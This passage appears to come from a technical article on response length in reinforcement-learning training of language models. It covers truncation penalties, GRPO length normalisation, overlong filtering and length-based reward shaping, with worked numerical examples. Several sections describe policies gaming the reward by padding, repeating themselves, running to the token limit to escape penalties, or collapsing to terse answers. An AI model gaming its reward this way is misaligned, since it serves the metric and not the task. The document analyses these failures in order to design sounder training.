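More text gives a response more chances to satisfy a criterion. One of the initial criteria for each question is whether the reasoning is focused and efficient, which might have limited length. But the method drops any criterion on which all eight responses to a question get the same verdict, because such a criterion can't distinguish between them. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the method drops the focus criterion for this reason.

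This run had no separate non-stop penalty, but its other rewards had a similar effect. The model had to reason before giving its answer in a marked place, so a response that reached the 1,024-token limit before the answer would have lost the accuracy and format rewards. Together these were worth up to 1.0, twice the most it could get from the criteria. Responses still grew longer, which is consistent with a penalty that only matters near the limit.

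The longer responses did little harm to accuracy. The model scored 78.0, 65.8 and 65.9 percent on three tests with the length penalty, and 77.2, 64.6 and 65.2 percent without it. Two of the tests have only 1,000 questions, so chance may explain part of the difference. The increase in computation and reading time was clearer.

### Stopping just under the limit

To see how a non-stop penalty affects a length-biased reward, suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points for every 100 tokens, whatever they contain, and gives a 200-token answer a score of 1.5. The budget is 1,024 tokens. The policy can't control its length exactly, so suppose its response lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 tokens and a mean that training can change.

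Raising the average by one token earns about 0.001 points from the length bias, but it also pushes a few more responses over the limit. The expected score is highest when the two effects balance:

0.001 · (1 − q) = (s − t) · f

Here q is the truncation rate, s the score of a response that finishes right at the limit (2.3 in this example), t the score for truncated responses, and f the density of the bell curve at the limit.

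| Score for truncated responses | Best average length | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (no penalty) | As long as possible | Approaches 100% |
| −1 | 796 tokens | 1.1% |
| −10 | 745 tokens | 0.3% |

The first row assumes that the reward model scores a truncated response as highly as a finished one of the same length, so nothing stops the policy from running past the limit every time. A penalty of −1 prevents this, but the best average length is still almost four times the original answer's 200 tokens. Changing the penalty from −1 to −10 shortens the average by only 51 tokens.

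Halving the budget to 512 tokens, with the score at −1, would reduce the best average length to about 290. The budget therefore affects padding much more than the size of the penalty does, but a smaller budget also cuts off answers that need to be longer.

Someone who tracked only the truncation rate during training would see it fall to 1 percent, as in the table, and might conclude that the policy had learned to be concise. Detecting padding also requires tracking the length of finished responses and checking whether longer ones are better.

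A policy can exploit a length reward and still emit the stop token. Ye and colleagues saw repetition when they rewarded long reasoning, and that repetition would avoid a non-stop penalty as long as each response ended within the token budget.

Another example from Ye and colleagues shows why such padding can be hard to identify. The problem asks for the probability that a three-digit number ending in 0 is divisible by 4. A model trained with the length bonus reached the correct answer, 1/2, by step 7 and was still restating it at step 23. Ye and colleagues describe some of these later steps as verification, since the model tried three approaches that all led to the same answer. The same model trained only on correctness gave a shorter solution with the wrong answer, 2/9. Some of the additional text may therefore have come from a useful habit of checking, even though it added nothing to this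 answer, and a non-stop penalty applies to checking and repetition alike.

### Rewards for every token

A reward can also favour length because each additional token adds to the total. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, ran into this when they tried to train models without preference data. They started with a pretrained model, fine-tuned it on example answers, and used the difference between the two models as a reward. For each token y_j, the reward was

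r(y_j) = log [ p_SFT(y_j | preceding text) / p_PT(y_j | preceding text) ]

where p_SFT is the probability under the fine-tuned model and p_PT the probability under the pretrained one. A token earns a positive reward if fine-tuning made it more likely.

During PPO, responses kept getting longer and their quality fell. Zhang and colleagues found that almost every token received a non-negative reward, regardless of what it contributed to the answer. The stop token received no special reward to offset what the policy could gain by continuing.

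This is likely from the start of training because PPO begins with the fine-tuned model as its policy. When that model samples a token, the average log-ratio is the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and pretrained models, which is never negative. The expected reward for one more token is therefore zero or positive at every step. This is the KL penalty with its sign reversed, since it rewards the policy for differing from the pretrained model.

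A fixed non-stop penalty is a weak defence here. If tokens earn c on average, a response that runs to a budget of B tokens earns c · (B − n) more than one that stops after n. Subtracting a penalty P makes the shorter response better only if

P > c · (B − n)

If each token adds 0.05 to the reward, the non-stop penalty would have to exceed about 41 to make running to a 1,024-token limit score worse than stopping after a 200-token answer. Even then, the policy would earn the most reward by stopping just before the limit.

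Zhang and colleagues instead added up the log-ratios and gave the total as a single reward at the stop token. They report that this solved the runaway growth because the model no longer had an incentive to write long responses. That explanation is incomplete, because the log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so a finished response receives the same total under both designs. If longer responses had higher totals before the change, they still did afterwards.

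The timing of the reward could still matter, because PPO relies on an imperfect critic. Suppose a response has 100 tokens that earn 0.1 each, followed by a stop token that earns nothing. Suppose also that the critic wrongly predicts zero throughout and that λ is 0.95, as in these experiments.

| Token | Advantage with a reward for each token | Advantage with one reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 60 tokens before the stop token | 1.91 | 0.46 |
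| 20 tokens before the stop token | 1.28 | 3.58 |
| Stop token | 0 | 10 |

The stop token has the lowest advantage in the response when there is a reward for each token, and the highest when there is a single reward at the end, in which case the update strongly favours stopping. An accurate critic would give the same advantages under both designs, because its value estimates would include all the reward the policy could still get by continuing. The researchers trained their critic for a while before updating the policy, so its errors would have been smaller than in this example. Still, the new design may have worked partly because the critic's errors hid the incentive to continue.

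Truncation is another possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues say in their appendix that they assigned the total reward only at the stop token. A truncated response would then receive nothing, while a finished one received a positive total, which amounts to a large non-stop penalty. But the formula in the main text also assigns the total at the last token of a response that has no stop token, so truncation would carry no penalty.

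If the incentive to write more survived the change, responses should still have become somewhat longer. The paper's results on AlpacaEval, a test of chat ability, suggest that they did. A language model judges each response against a reference answer, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. The length-controlled version adjusts the win rate for the judge's preference for long answers.

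| Model and fine-tuning data | Win rate before PPO | Win rate after PPO | Length-controlled, before | Length-controlled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Tülu 2 data | 4.6% | 13.2% | 9.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, Tülu 2 data | 5.0% | 8.0% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Mistral 7B, with added GPT-4 answers | 16.2% | 21.2% | 22.6% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, with added GPT-4 answers | 14.3% | 23.5% | 19.7% | 19.2% |

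In the last two rows, the ordinary win rate rose by 5 and 9 points while the length-controlled rate fell slightly, probably because the models wrote longer answers and the judge preferred them. In the first two rows, the length-controlled rate also rose, so length can't account for the whole improvement. These win rates are only indirect evidence about length. Average response lengths before and after PPO would show whether the answers got longer.

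### Dividing by length in GRPO

The reward can be indifferent to length and training can still lengthen some responses. In its original form, GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group:

change in weights ∝ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t A_i · gradient of log p(o_i,t | preceding text)

As before, G is the group size, A_i is the advantage of response i, and |o_i| is the number of tokens in that response. The factor 1/|o_i| shrinks the effect on each token as the response gets longer.

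In the earlier group of four, one response was correct and three were wrong, and each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58. If one wrong response has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, GRPO gives each token of the first a weight of −0.0058 and each token of the second a weight of −0.00058, so it discourages each token of the longer response a tenth as strongly.

For correct answers, the bias is reversed and favors short responses. Their positive advantage is spread over fewer tokens, so training reinforces each token more strongly than in a long response.

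*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias and proposed a corrected algorithm called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It replaces the division by response length with division by a constant, such as the generation budget. It also stops dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the two wrong answers compare as follows:

| Wrong answer | GRPO, per token | GRPO, whole response | Dr. GRPO, per token | Dr. GRPO, whole response |
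|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.0058 | −0.58 | −0.000125 | −0.0125 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.00058 | −0.58 | −0.000125 | −0.125 |

Dr. GRPO gives the tokens of both responses the same weight. Its smaller numbers don't matter, because a trainer can compensate with a higher learning rate. The paper reports that standard GRPO artificially lengthened responses, especially incorrect ones, and that the correction saved tokens without reducing reasoning performance.

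The effect on incorrect responses makes sense if one looks at what the original formula rewards. Leaving out the standard deviation, which is the same for the whole group, GRPO acts as if each response earned

(r − μ) / |o|

where r is its reward and μ the group's average. If a response has the same chance of being correct at every length, this quantity averages to zero at every length. The pressure to shorten correct answers and the pressure to lengthen wrong ones cancel out.

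They stop cancelling once the text so far shows how the response is likely to turn out. In the group of four, μ is 0.25. If the policy has made an error it can't recover from, it would get −0.0025 by ending after 100 tokens and −0.00025 by ending after 1,000, so it has an incentive to keep going. If the response is almost certain to be right, the policy has an incentive to stop as soon as it can.

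This dilution also weakens the non-stop penalty. Truncated responses are the longest in a group, so GRPO divides their negative advantage by the largest token count. The earlier group of eight had four correct answers, two wrong ones and two truncated responses that earn −1. Suppose the budget is 4,096 tokens and a wrong answer ends after 512.

| Response | Advantage | Weight per token under GRPO |
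|---|---|---|
| Wrong, ends after 512 tokens | −0.30 | −0.00059 |
| Truncated at 4,096 tokens | −1.51 | −0.00037 |
| Wrong, ends after 4,000 tokens | −0.30 | −0.00008 |

The truncated response has by far the worst advantage, yet GRPO discourages each of its tokens less than those of the short wrong answer. A larger penalty wouldn't help much, since the advantage is already close to this group's floor of −1.73. The pressure is weakest in the last row, so a wrong response is discouraged least per token when it fills almost the whole budget and then stops.

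With a constant divisor, each token of the truncated response would get five times as much negative pressure as each token of either wrong answer, because the advantages without the standard deviation are −1.25 and −0.25 and length no longer affects the ratio of the per-token pressures. A trainer who adds a non-stop penalty to GRPO should therefore check how the software averages the loss. Dr. GRPO removes only the length bias that comes from this averaging, so if the reward model gives long answers higher scores, training will still favour them.

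### When responses become too short

The KL penalty is one part of training that favours shorter responses. It tends to grow with response length, so it can offset part of a reward model's length bias. In the earlier example, the reward model added 0.001 points per token. With β = 0.05 and an average log-ratio of 0.005, the KL penalty subtracts 0.00025 per token, a quarter of that bonus. The average log-ratio would have to reach 0.02 for the penalty to cancel the bonus.

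Ye and colleagues wanted models to reason at greater length, so they saw this drawback as an obstacle and introduced their length bonus partly to compensate for it. They also trained models with only a reward for correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B didn't learn to write longer solutions to mathematics problems. Qwen2.5 7B did, but not when trained on coding problems. The effect of a correctness reward on length thus depends on the starting model and the task, so it is risky to predict a run's behaviour from the reward alone.

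In the audio experiments, Yu and colleagues trained a model using standard GRPO with the same kind of reward, for accuracy and format only. Over the 400 training steps, response length was steady for a while and then fell almost to zero. In an example they print, this model answers a question about a speaker's intentions with a single sentence and picks the wrong option, while the model trained with their full method works through the dialogue and gets it right.

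They describe the collapse as a shortcut, since the policy could earn the accuracy reward without explaining its answer. That explains why the reward didn't prevent the collapse, but not why length fell. The KL penalty is an unlikely cause. Its coefficient was only 0.001, so even with an average log-ratio of 0.1 per token, a 200-token explanation would have reduced the reward by 0.02, compared with the 0.9 earned for a correct answer.

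Long explanations may have made the model slightly more likely to make a mistake or break the required format. If the software divided by response length, that would have magnified any such advantage of short correct answers. The experiments don't separate these possibilities.

The collapsed model was still more accurate than the model before training. Its score rose from 65.2 to 75.2 percent on one test, from 56.7 to 62.2 on another and from 60.6 to 63.1 on the third. Many of the questions may need careful listening more than long reasoning. The full method did better on all three tests, but it added both the criteria and the length penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much losing the explanations reduced accuracy.

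A non-stop penalty can't reverse a collapse like this. Once responses contain only a few tokens, none reach the token limit, so the penalty never applies. Before that point, it can only add to the pressure to be brief. The truncation rate would fall to zero during the collapse, just as it would if the policy were learning to finish good answers on time.

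## Penalising truncated responses or leaving them out of training

A non-stop penalty treats every truncated response as a failure. That was usually fair when models wrote one-sentence summaries. But reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and some responses that reach the limit would have been correct if the limit had been higher. Many trainers therefore use overlong filtering, which leaves truncated responses out of the training update.

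*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source reinforcement learning system, introduced overlong filtering and reported that it made training more stable and improved performance. Some later experiments also found a benefit, but others found that filtering made truncation more common.

### Unfair punishment and free failures

By default, the system in *DAPO* penalised truncated responses. The paper argues that this adds noise, because it can punish sound reasoning just for being too long. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, for example, the penalty discourages a correct derivation that needs 8,300 tokens as if it were wrong.

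Truncated responses can also earn rewards they don't deserve, as they could have under Tülu 3's mathematics checker. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes weaker models that give the right answer and then keep writing aimlessly until they hit the limit. Giving these responses a reward of 1 trains the policy not to stop. Filtering removes them from training, whereas a non-stop penalty would punish them.

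The main objection to filtering is that truncated responses go unpenalised, while finished wrong answers get a negative advantage. On a problem it will probably get wrong, the policy can therefore avoid the penalty by writing until the limit instead of finishing an answer. A policy stuck repeating itself also gets no training signal to stop.

### Filtering in the group of eight

The earlier group of eight had four correct answers, two wrong ones and two truncated responses. With filtering, the advantages depend on whether the software calculates the group's mean and standard deviation before or after it removes the truncated responses. In this table, a truncated response counts as 0 in any statistics that include it.

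| Treatment of truncated responses | Correct | Wrong | Truncated | Sum over the six finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, with a reward of 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| Removed after calculating the statistics | 1.00 | −1.00 | None | 2.00 |
| Removed before calculating the statistics | 0.71 | −1.41 | None | 0 |

All six finished responses end in a stop token, so the last column gives a rough measure of how strongly the update favours finishing. If the software calculates the statistics before removing the truncated responses, the advantages of the finished responses add up to a positive number, because these responses did better overall than an average that includes the two truncated ones. If it removes the truncated responses first, the advantages of the remaining six add up to zero, and the update discourages stopping after wrong answers as much as it encourages stopping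 after correct ones.

Filtering does protect good reasoning in truncated responses. Suppose again that the four correct and two truncated responses all begin with the right method. The net push on that method's opening tokens is 2.0 if the truncated responses stay in with a reward of 0, 4.0 if the software removes them after calculating the statistics, and 2.8 if it removes them before.

The order matters most on hard problems. If seven of eight responses hit the limit and the eighth is correct, statistics from the whole group give the correct response an advantage of 2.65. If the software removes the seven first, the correct response has nothing to be compared with, so its advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from it.

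Calculating the statistics before removing truncated responses has a drawback if those responses have a large negative reward. With a reward of −10, the correct answers have an advantage of 0.65 and the wrong ones 0.43, the same as without filtering. The trainer leaves the truncated responses out of the update, but their rewards still cause it to reinforce wrong answers.

Descriptions of filtering often leave it unclear whether truncated responses are removed before or after the advantages are calculated. *DAPO* masks the loss of truncated responses, which suggests that the advantages are calculated first. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* tests several masks, and the name of one, Adv-Mask-Before, suggests that it is applied before the advantages are calculated.

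### Four token limits

The most systematic comparison is by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages with increasing token limits. At each stage, they trained two copies of the same starting model, leaving truncated responses out of the update for one and giving them a negative reward for the other.

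| Token limit | Result of filtering, compared with penalising |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | Clearly better |
| 16,000 | Slightly better |
| 24,000 | About the same |
| 32,000 | Worse |

The researchers attribute the trend to the amount of noise. About 30 percent of responses exceeded the 8,000-token limit at the start of the first stage, so penalising them all would have punished a lot of sound reasoning. Higher limits cut off fewer responses, so penalties did less damage. At 32,000 tokens, they say, the penalty taught the model to reason more concisely and finish within the limit.

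Their version of GRPO probably made the noise worse. It doesn't divide each response's loss by its length, so a truncated response of 8,000 tokens counts twice as much as a finished one of 4,000.

The paper gives exact scores for the last stage. AIME is a mathematics competition for school students, and LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems. The researchers tested both models with the 32,000-token limit used in training and with twice that limit.

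| Test | Filtered, 32,000 | Penalised, 32,000 | Filtered, 64,000 | Penalised, 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2% | 71.4% | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3% | 63.5% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1% | 48.0% | 45.7% | 48.7% |

The penalised model did better in every comparison, but most of the gaps are small. The AIME scores are averages over 64 attempts per problem, and the researchers report a standard deviation of 0.7 points for such an average on AIME 2024. The difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of about 1 point, so chance could explain a gap of 1.2. The gap of about 3 points on the newer programming test is harder to attribute to chance.

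Doubling the token limit at test time raised both of the filtered model's AIME scores by 2.2 points, and the penalised model's by 1.6 and 1.3. This is consistent with the filtered model running out of tokens more often. An earlier project, DeepCoder, concluded that filtering helps a model use longer limits than it trained with. In this experiment, the penalised model kept its lead at 64,000 tokens, though the lead on mathematics shrank.

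Each stage started from the model trained with filtering in the previous stage, so the 32,000-token result supports switching from filtering to a penalty late in training. It doesn't show how a model trained with a penalty from the beginning would turn out.

Filtering at a low limit also wastes a lot of computation. Responses in the 8,000-token stage averaged a little over 5,000 tokens at first, so if 30 percent of them ran to the limit, filtering discarded almost half of all the tokens the model generated. The stage was still useful. Average length fell to about 4,000 tokens over roughly 600 steps, and a model that skipped this stage reached only 51.8 percent on AIME 2025 after the next one, compared with 56.7 percent for a model that went through it.

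If the length measurements come from the filtered run, which the later stages built on, the drop in length also shows that a low limit can shorten responses when truncated ones are left out of training. One reason may be that the update can only reinforce responses that finished within the limit.

However, according to *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, the Skywork team saw no clear benefit from filtering at 8,000 tokens. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* does show that the accuracy of finished responses kept rising with Adv-Mask-Before. But that measure ignores truncated responses, so it can rise even while the policy solves fewer problems overall.

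### Unfinished reasoning and endless repetition

Whether to penalise a truncated response depends on what it contains. *Tricks or Traps?* tested filtering, which leaves truncated responses out of training, on two versions of Qwen3-8B, a base model and one already tuned for chat, with response limits of 8,000 to 20,000 tokens. Filtering clearly improved accuracy and shortened responses at the 8,000-token limit, but at 20,000 tokens it brought little benefit and responses grew longer than they did without it.

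To see why, the researchers measured repetition. Their program starts where a response was cut off and searches backwards for repeated text. If it finds more than a set amount, it classes the response as a "no-stop repetition". The repeat ratio is the share of truncated responses that fall in this class.

Repetition was more common among truncated responses with a 20,000-token limit than with an 8,000-token limit. This makes sense because a response that repeats itself forever will hit any limit, while ordinary reasoning usually ends at some point, so raising the limit lets most ordinary responses finish. Filtering out truncated responses therefore mostly spares long but reasonable attempts from a penalty when the limit is low, but mostly spares loops when it is high.

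The same measurements also support filtering. The chat-tuned model's repeat ratio rose during training without filtering, but fell and stayed low with it. The researchers conclude that penalising unfinished responses had damaged the model's ability to stop at the right point, and that filtering helped to restore it.

A lower repeat ratio doesn't necessarily mean fewer loops. If 8 out of 10 truncated responses are loops, the ratio is 80 percent. If truncated responses then grow to 40 while loops stay at 8, the ratio falls to 20 percent, even though the policy fails to finish four times as often. The number of loops per thousand responses would be a better measure, because it doesn't depend on how many other responses ran out of tokens.

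Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, reached the opposite conclusion about loops. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems using Python programs. Filtering out truncated responses early in the project brought no benefit and increased the share of responses that were truncated. They suggest that this was because many of those responses were repetitive and, without negative feedback, training did nothing to discourage them. They give no figures for this experiment and present it as practical experience, not as proof that filtering can't work.

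They kept truncated responses in training and gave them what they call a negative reward. Their reward formula gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so they probably mean the negative advantage that a 0 receives when other responses in the group are correct. They also trained on only half of the responses they generated. They chose half of the failures at random, so truncated responses were as likely to stay in as finished wrong answers.

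In their first stage of training, which had an 8,000-token limit, the truncation rate rose above 10 percent several times but soon fell each time. After 300 steps it had settled at around 10 percent and scores had stopped improving, so they raised the limit to 12,000. Average length then grew from 4,000 to 6,000 tokens and scores improved, which suggests that by then the lower limit was also cutting off useful reasoning.

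Shang and colleagues also tried to target repetition directly, by making correct responses with repeated phrases less likely to enter the update. This lowered the model's reasoning scores. When they examined the affected responses, they found that the detector couldn't reliably distinguish loops from careful work, such as running two similar calculations with different inputs to check a result. Any rule that penalises loops but spares other truncated responses would face the same difficulty.

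### What training optimises when truncated responses disappear

In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) show mathematically how filtering truncated responses out of PPO training can make truncation more common. A trainer can filter them out of the policy's update, the critic's training, or both.

As before, the policy finishes a response with probability p, and the average reward is m for finished responses and t for truncated ones. A critic trained on all responses learns to predict the expected reward, p·m + (1 − p)·t, while one trained only on finished responses learns to predict m.

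If π(y) is the probability of response y and R(y) its reward, then

m = Σ π(y)·R(y) / p, with p = Σ π(y)

where both sums run over finished responses only. By the quotient rule, the gradient of m is

∇m = Σ ∇π(y)·R(y) / p − m·∇p / p

Since ∇p is the sum of ∇π(y) over the same responses, the two terms combine. Replacing ∇π(y) with the equivalent π(y)·∇log π(y) then gives

∇m = Σ [π(y) / p] · (R(y) − m) · ∇log π(y)

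The fraction π(y)/p is the probability of response y among those that finish, and R(y) − m is its advantage according to a critic that predicts m. The right-hand side is therefore the average update when the trainer leaves truncated responses out of both the policy update and the critic's training. That update raises m, the average reward of finished responses, and its objective no longer includes the probability of finishing.

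Suppose, for example, that a policy can solve a problem in two ways. A short method always finishes and is right 40 percent of the time. A long method finishes only 20 percent of the time, but is right 90 percent of the time when it does.

| Share of attempts using the long method | Truncation rate | Accuracy of finished responses | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 40% | 48% | 29% |
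| 90% | 72% | 72% | 20% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 18% |

Filtering truncated responses out of both networks' training data moves the policy toward the lower rows of this table. Accuracy among finished responses more than doubles, but the policy solves fewer than half as many problems. A trainer who tracks only that accuracy would think the run was going well.

Zhou and colleagues propose to filter only the policy's update, which they call actor-only filtering because the policy is also known as the actor. The critic still trains on every response, so its prediction V is the full expected reward, p·m + (1 − p)·t. The average update over finished responses becomes

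∇m + (m − V)·∇log p

The second term makes finishing more likely whenever finished responses receive higher rewards than truncated ones. The policy's update excludes truncated responses, but their low rewards reduce V, which raises the advantage of every finished response.

The difference m − V equals (1 − p)·(m − t), so this term is stronger when truncation is more common. Averaged over all responses, the pressure to finish under actor-only filtering is 1 − p times as strong as in training without filtering. That is nine-tenths as strong when 90 percent of responses are truncated and one-tenth when 10 percent are. Actor-only filtering can therefore stop a runaway increase in truncation, but it does little to reduce a rate that is already low.

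The same reasoning applies to GRPO, where the group's mean takes the place of the critic. Removing truncated responses before calculating the mean corresponds to filtering both networks, and removing them afterwards corresponds to actor-only filtering. This is why the sum in the last column of the group-of-eight table was 0 in the first case and 2 in the second.

The proof treats a whole response as a single action, assumes an accurate critic, and leaves out the KL penalty and PPO's limits on each update. In practice, the critic predicts at every token, and a critic trained only on finished responses compares each token with the finished continuations of the same text. Zhou and colleagues point out that the exact result may not hold in that case. They also prove that leaving truncated responses out of the policy's update introduces a bias at most proportional to the truncation rate, so filtering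 makes little difference when almost every response finishes.

### The EasyPPO experiments

To test the theory, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 open-ended programming problems with graded scores and a 32,768-token limit. Each step used 512 responses, and the critic trained alone for the first 30 steps. They repeated the comparison on mathematics problems with the base version of the model and an 8,192-token limit.

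| Truncated responses | Programming, limit of 32,768 | Mathematics, limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in both networks' training | Reward collapsed repeatedly | Scores improved |
| Left out of both | Truncation rate approached 100%, and overall reward stayed low | Truncation rate rose, and scores fell |
| Left out of the policy's update only | Highest reward, but truncation spiked and reward dropped near step 160 | Scores improved at first, then collapsed |

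The middle row matches the prediction. In the programming run, the average reward of finished responses rose while truncation spread to almost all responses. A policy in this state has little chance of recovering under the same rule, because with 95 percent of responses truncated, only about 26 of the 512 would be left to learn from.

Each cell of this table describes a single run, which is weak evidence when training is this unstable. The evidence against filtering both networks is the strongest, because the same failure appeared on two tasks and the theory predicts it. The ranking of the other two methods is less certain because it differs between the tasks.

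Zhou and colleagues repeated actor-only filtering on the programming task with three different starting critics, and two of the three runs collapsed. They trace the remaining instability to noisy rewards, and truncated responses can add to that noise. Suppose every finished response to a problem earns 0.6 and every truncated one earns 0. The rewards don't vary if no responses are truncated, but their standard deviation is 0.3 if half are. The critic can't predict which responses will fail, so it keeps making errors on such problems even when its average prediction is right. These errors cause large changes to its weights.

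EasyPPO, their full method, combines actor-only filtering with two changes to the critic's training. The first gives each problem a weight proportional to

1 / max(σ, ε)

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for that problem and ε is a small constant that prevents extreme weights. Problems with erratic rewards then no longer dominate the critic's updates. The second change splits each batch into four parts and limits the size of the critic's update for each part separately, so that one extreme response affects a quarter of the batch instead of all of it. None of the three EasyPPO runs on the programming task collapsed.

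They also compared the methods on Search-R1, a set of questions that the model answers by searching over several turns. The table gives the best score from each run.

| Method | Programming | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without filtering | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO with actor-only filtering | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

These comparisons again use one run per method and task. The AIME scores come from 32 attempts per problem, for which *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* estimates a standard deviation of 1.2 points with its own model. If the figure is similar here, EasyPPO's 1.5-point lead over ordinary PPO could be chance. Taking the best score from each run also hides the later collapses, which are the main problem EasyPPO is meant to solve. The experiments therefore give better evidence that EasyPPO is stable than that it reaches higher scores.

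Actor-only filtering on its own did worse than no filtering on AIME. EasyPPO also changes the critic's training, so its results don't show that filtering the actor's update is necessary. A run with EasyPPO's critic training but no filtering would test that.

### Why the results differ

Many of the results are consistent with each other once we account for how many truncated responses would have succeeded with more tokens. Suppose 30 percent of responses hit the limit, a tenth of those are loops, and two-thirds of the rest would have reached a correct answer. A penalty would then punish 18 percent of all responses even though they would have been correct with more tokens. If only 3 percent hit the limit and four-fifths of those are loops, a penalty would wrongly punish just 0.4 percent, again assuming two-thirds of the rest would have been correct. Leaving truncated responses out of training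 therefore removes a lot of noise in the first case, but mostly keeps loops from being penalised in the second.

These numbers overstate the benefit of filtering, because long responses tend to come from hard problems, which the policy would often get wrong anyway. They still show why filtering could help *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* at 8,000 tokens and hurt it at 32,000, and why *Tricks or Traps?* found a similar trend between 8,000 and 20,000.

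The effect of a length limit depends on how long the policy's responses normally are. Responses in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* averaged over 5,000 tokens at the start, so many ordinary responses would have exceeded the 8,000-token limit. The model in *rStar2-Agent* started at around 1,000 tokens per response, so a response that reached its first limit of 8,000 tokens was far longer than normal and more likely to be a loop. This could explain why filtering failed in *rStar2-Agent*, if the early experiments used a similar limit and starting model.

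The ratio also changes during training. By the end of its first stage, the *rStar2-Agent* model averaged about 4,000 tokens, only half the limit. A penalty that mostly punishes loops early in a run may therefore punish more good reasoning as responses grow, until the trainer raises the limit.

Budget and repetition don't fully explain the difference in results. Skywork's model had a higher truncation rate than *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* at the same limit, so filtering should have helped it at least as much. The two projects may have calculated group statistics in a different order or weighted long responses differently, either of which could change the outcome. In the EasyPPO experiments, filtering for both networks failed at 8,192 tokens as well as at 32,768, which suggests that a low limit doesn't make up for an objective that ignores whether responses finish.

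Recent training recipes still differ in how they treat truncated responses. According to Zhou and colleagues, Nemotron-Cascade (December 2025) leaves them out during a stage of mathematics training with a 24,000-token limit, to avoid noisy penalties on unfinished reasoning. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, an earlier paper with several of the same authors, leaving them out made almost no difference at that limit. VAPO (2025) and HL-Gauss PPO (August 2026), two of the PPO methods that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison, keep truncated responses in training.

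A trainer can find out which situation applies by letting the policy continue a few hundred truncated responses with several times the budget. If many end in correct answers, the limit is cutting off good reasoning, and a penalty would punish it. If most still don't end, filtering them out would remove the signal the policy needs to learn to stop.

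## Penalties that grow with length, and other ways to keep responses within budget

A fixed penalty jumps from zero to its full amount at the token limit. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, a response whose stop token is its 8,000th token gets no penalty, while a response that needs one more token gets the full penalty. Trainers can instead make the penalty grow gradually with length. They can also change the budget during training, or end a response themselves before it runs out of tokens.

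### A penalty that starts before the limit

*DAPO*, which introduced overlong filtering, also proposed a gradual penalty called soft overlong punishment. For a response of L tokens, it adds this amount to the reward:

0, if L ≤ L_max − L_cache
(L_max − L_cache − L) / L_cache, if L_max − L_cache < L ≤ L_max
−1, if L > L_max

L_max is the generation budget, and L_cache is the number of tokens over which the penalty grows. In the published settings, L_max is 20,480 and L_cache is 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. Before the penalty is applied, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1.

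| Length | Penalty | Total if correct | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 tokens | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 tokens | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The formula depends only on the response's length, not on whether it has a stop token. A wrong answer that ends just before the limit earns about −2, almost the same as a truncated response. The drop at the limit is still large for correct answers, since a correct response that finishes with one token to spare earns about 0, while a response cut off just before giving the correct answer earns −2.

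Within the last 4,096 tokens, another 1,000 tokens of checking lowers the reward by 0.24. Since a correct answer earns 2 more than a wrong one, the checking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 12 percentage points. There is no length penalty below 16,384 tokens, so the penalty can suppress useful reasoning near the limit but does not discourage padding in shorter responses.

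*DAPO*'s ablation adds one technique at a time, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 38 to 41 percent when soft overlong punishment was added. Each score averages 32 attempts per problem. If such an average has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, as in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, the difference between two scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the 3-point gain is encouraging but could be partly chance. The ablation lists the penalty as an addition to overlong filtering. If both were active, the penalty would mainly have affected long responses that finished.

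In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested a version that applies the penalty only to correct responses, with a budget of about 14,000 tokens and an interval of 2,000. A wrong answer earns −1 at any length, so the penalty adds no incentive to stop early on problems the policy can't solve. A truncated response also earns −1.

Changing the length at which the penalty starts can also change the length at which responses bunch. *LenGuard-GPC* (2026) raises this concern about a bonus for reaching a minimum length, which it considers as a way to keep reasoning from becoming too short. With a single threshold, the policy may write just enough to get the bonus, so the method instead gives a lower bonus in one range of lengths and a higher one in the next. With a ramp like *DAPO*'s, responses could similarly bunch just under 16,384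 tokens if the rest of the reward favours length.

### Comparing lengths within a group

A fixed threshold can't suit both an arithmetic question and an olympiad problem. Some trainers therefore compare each response with others to the same prompt. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, list Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from 2025, among the projects that use such comparisons. A simple rule of this kind adds

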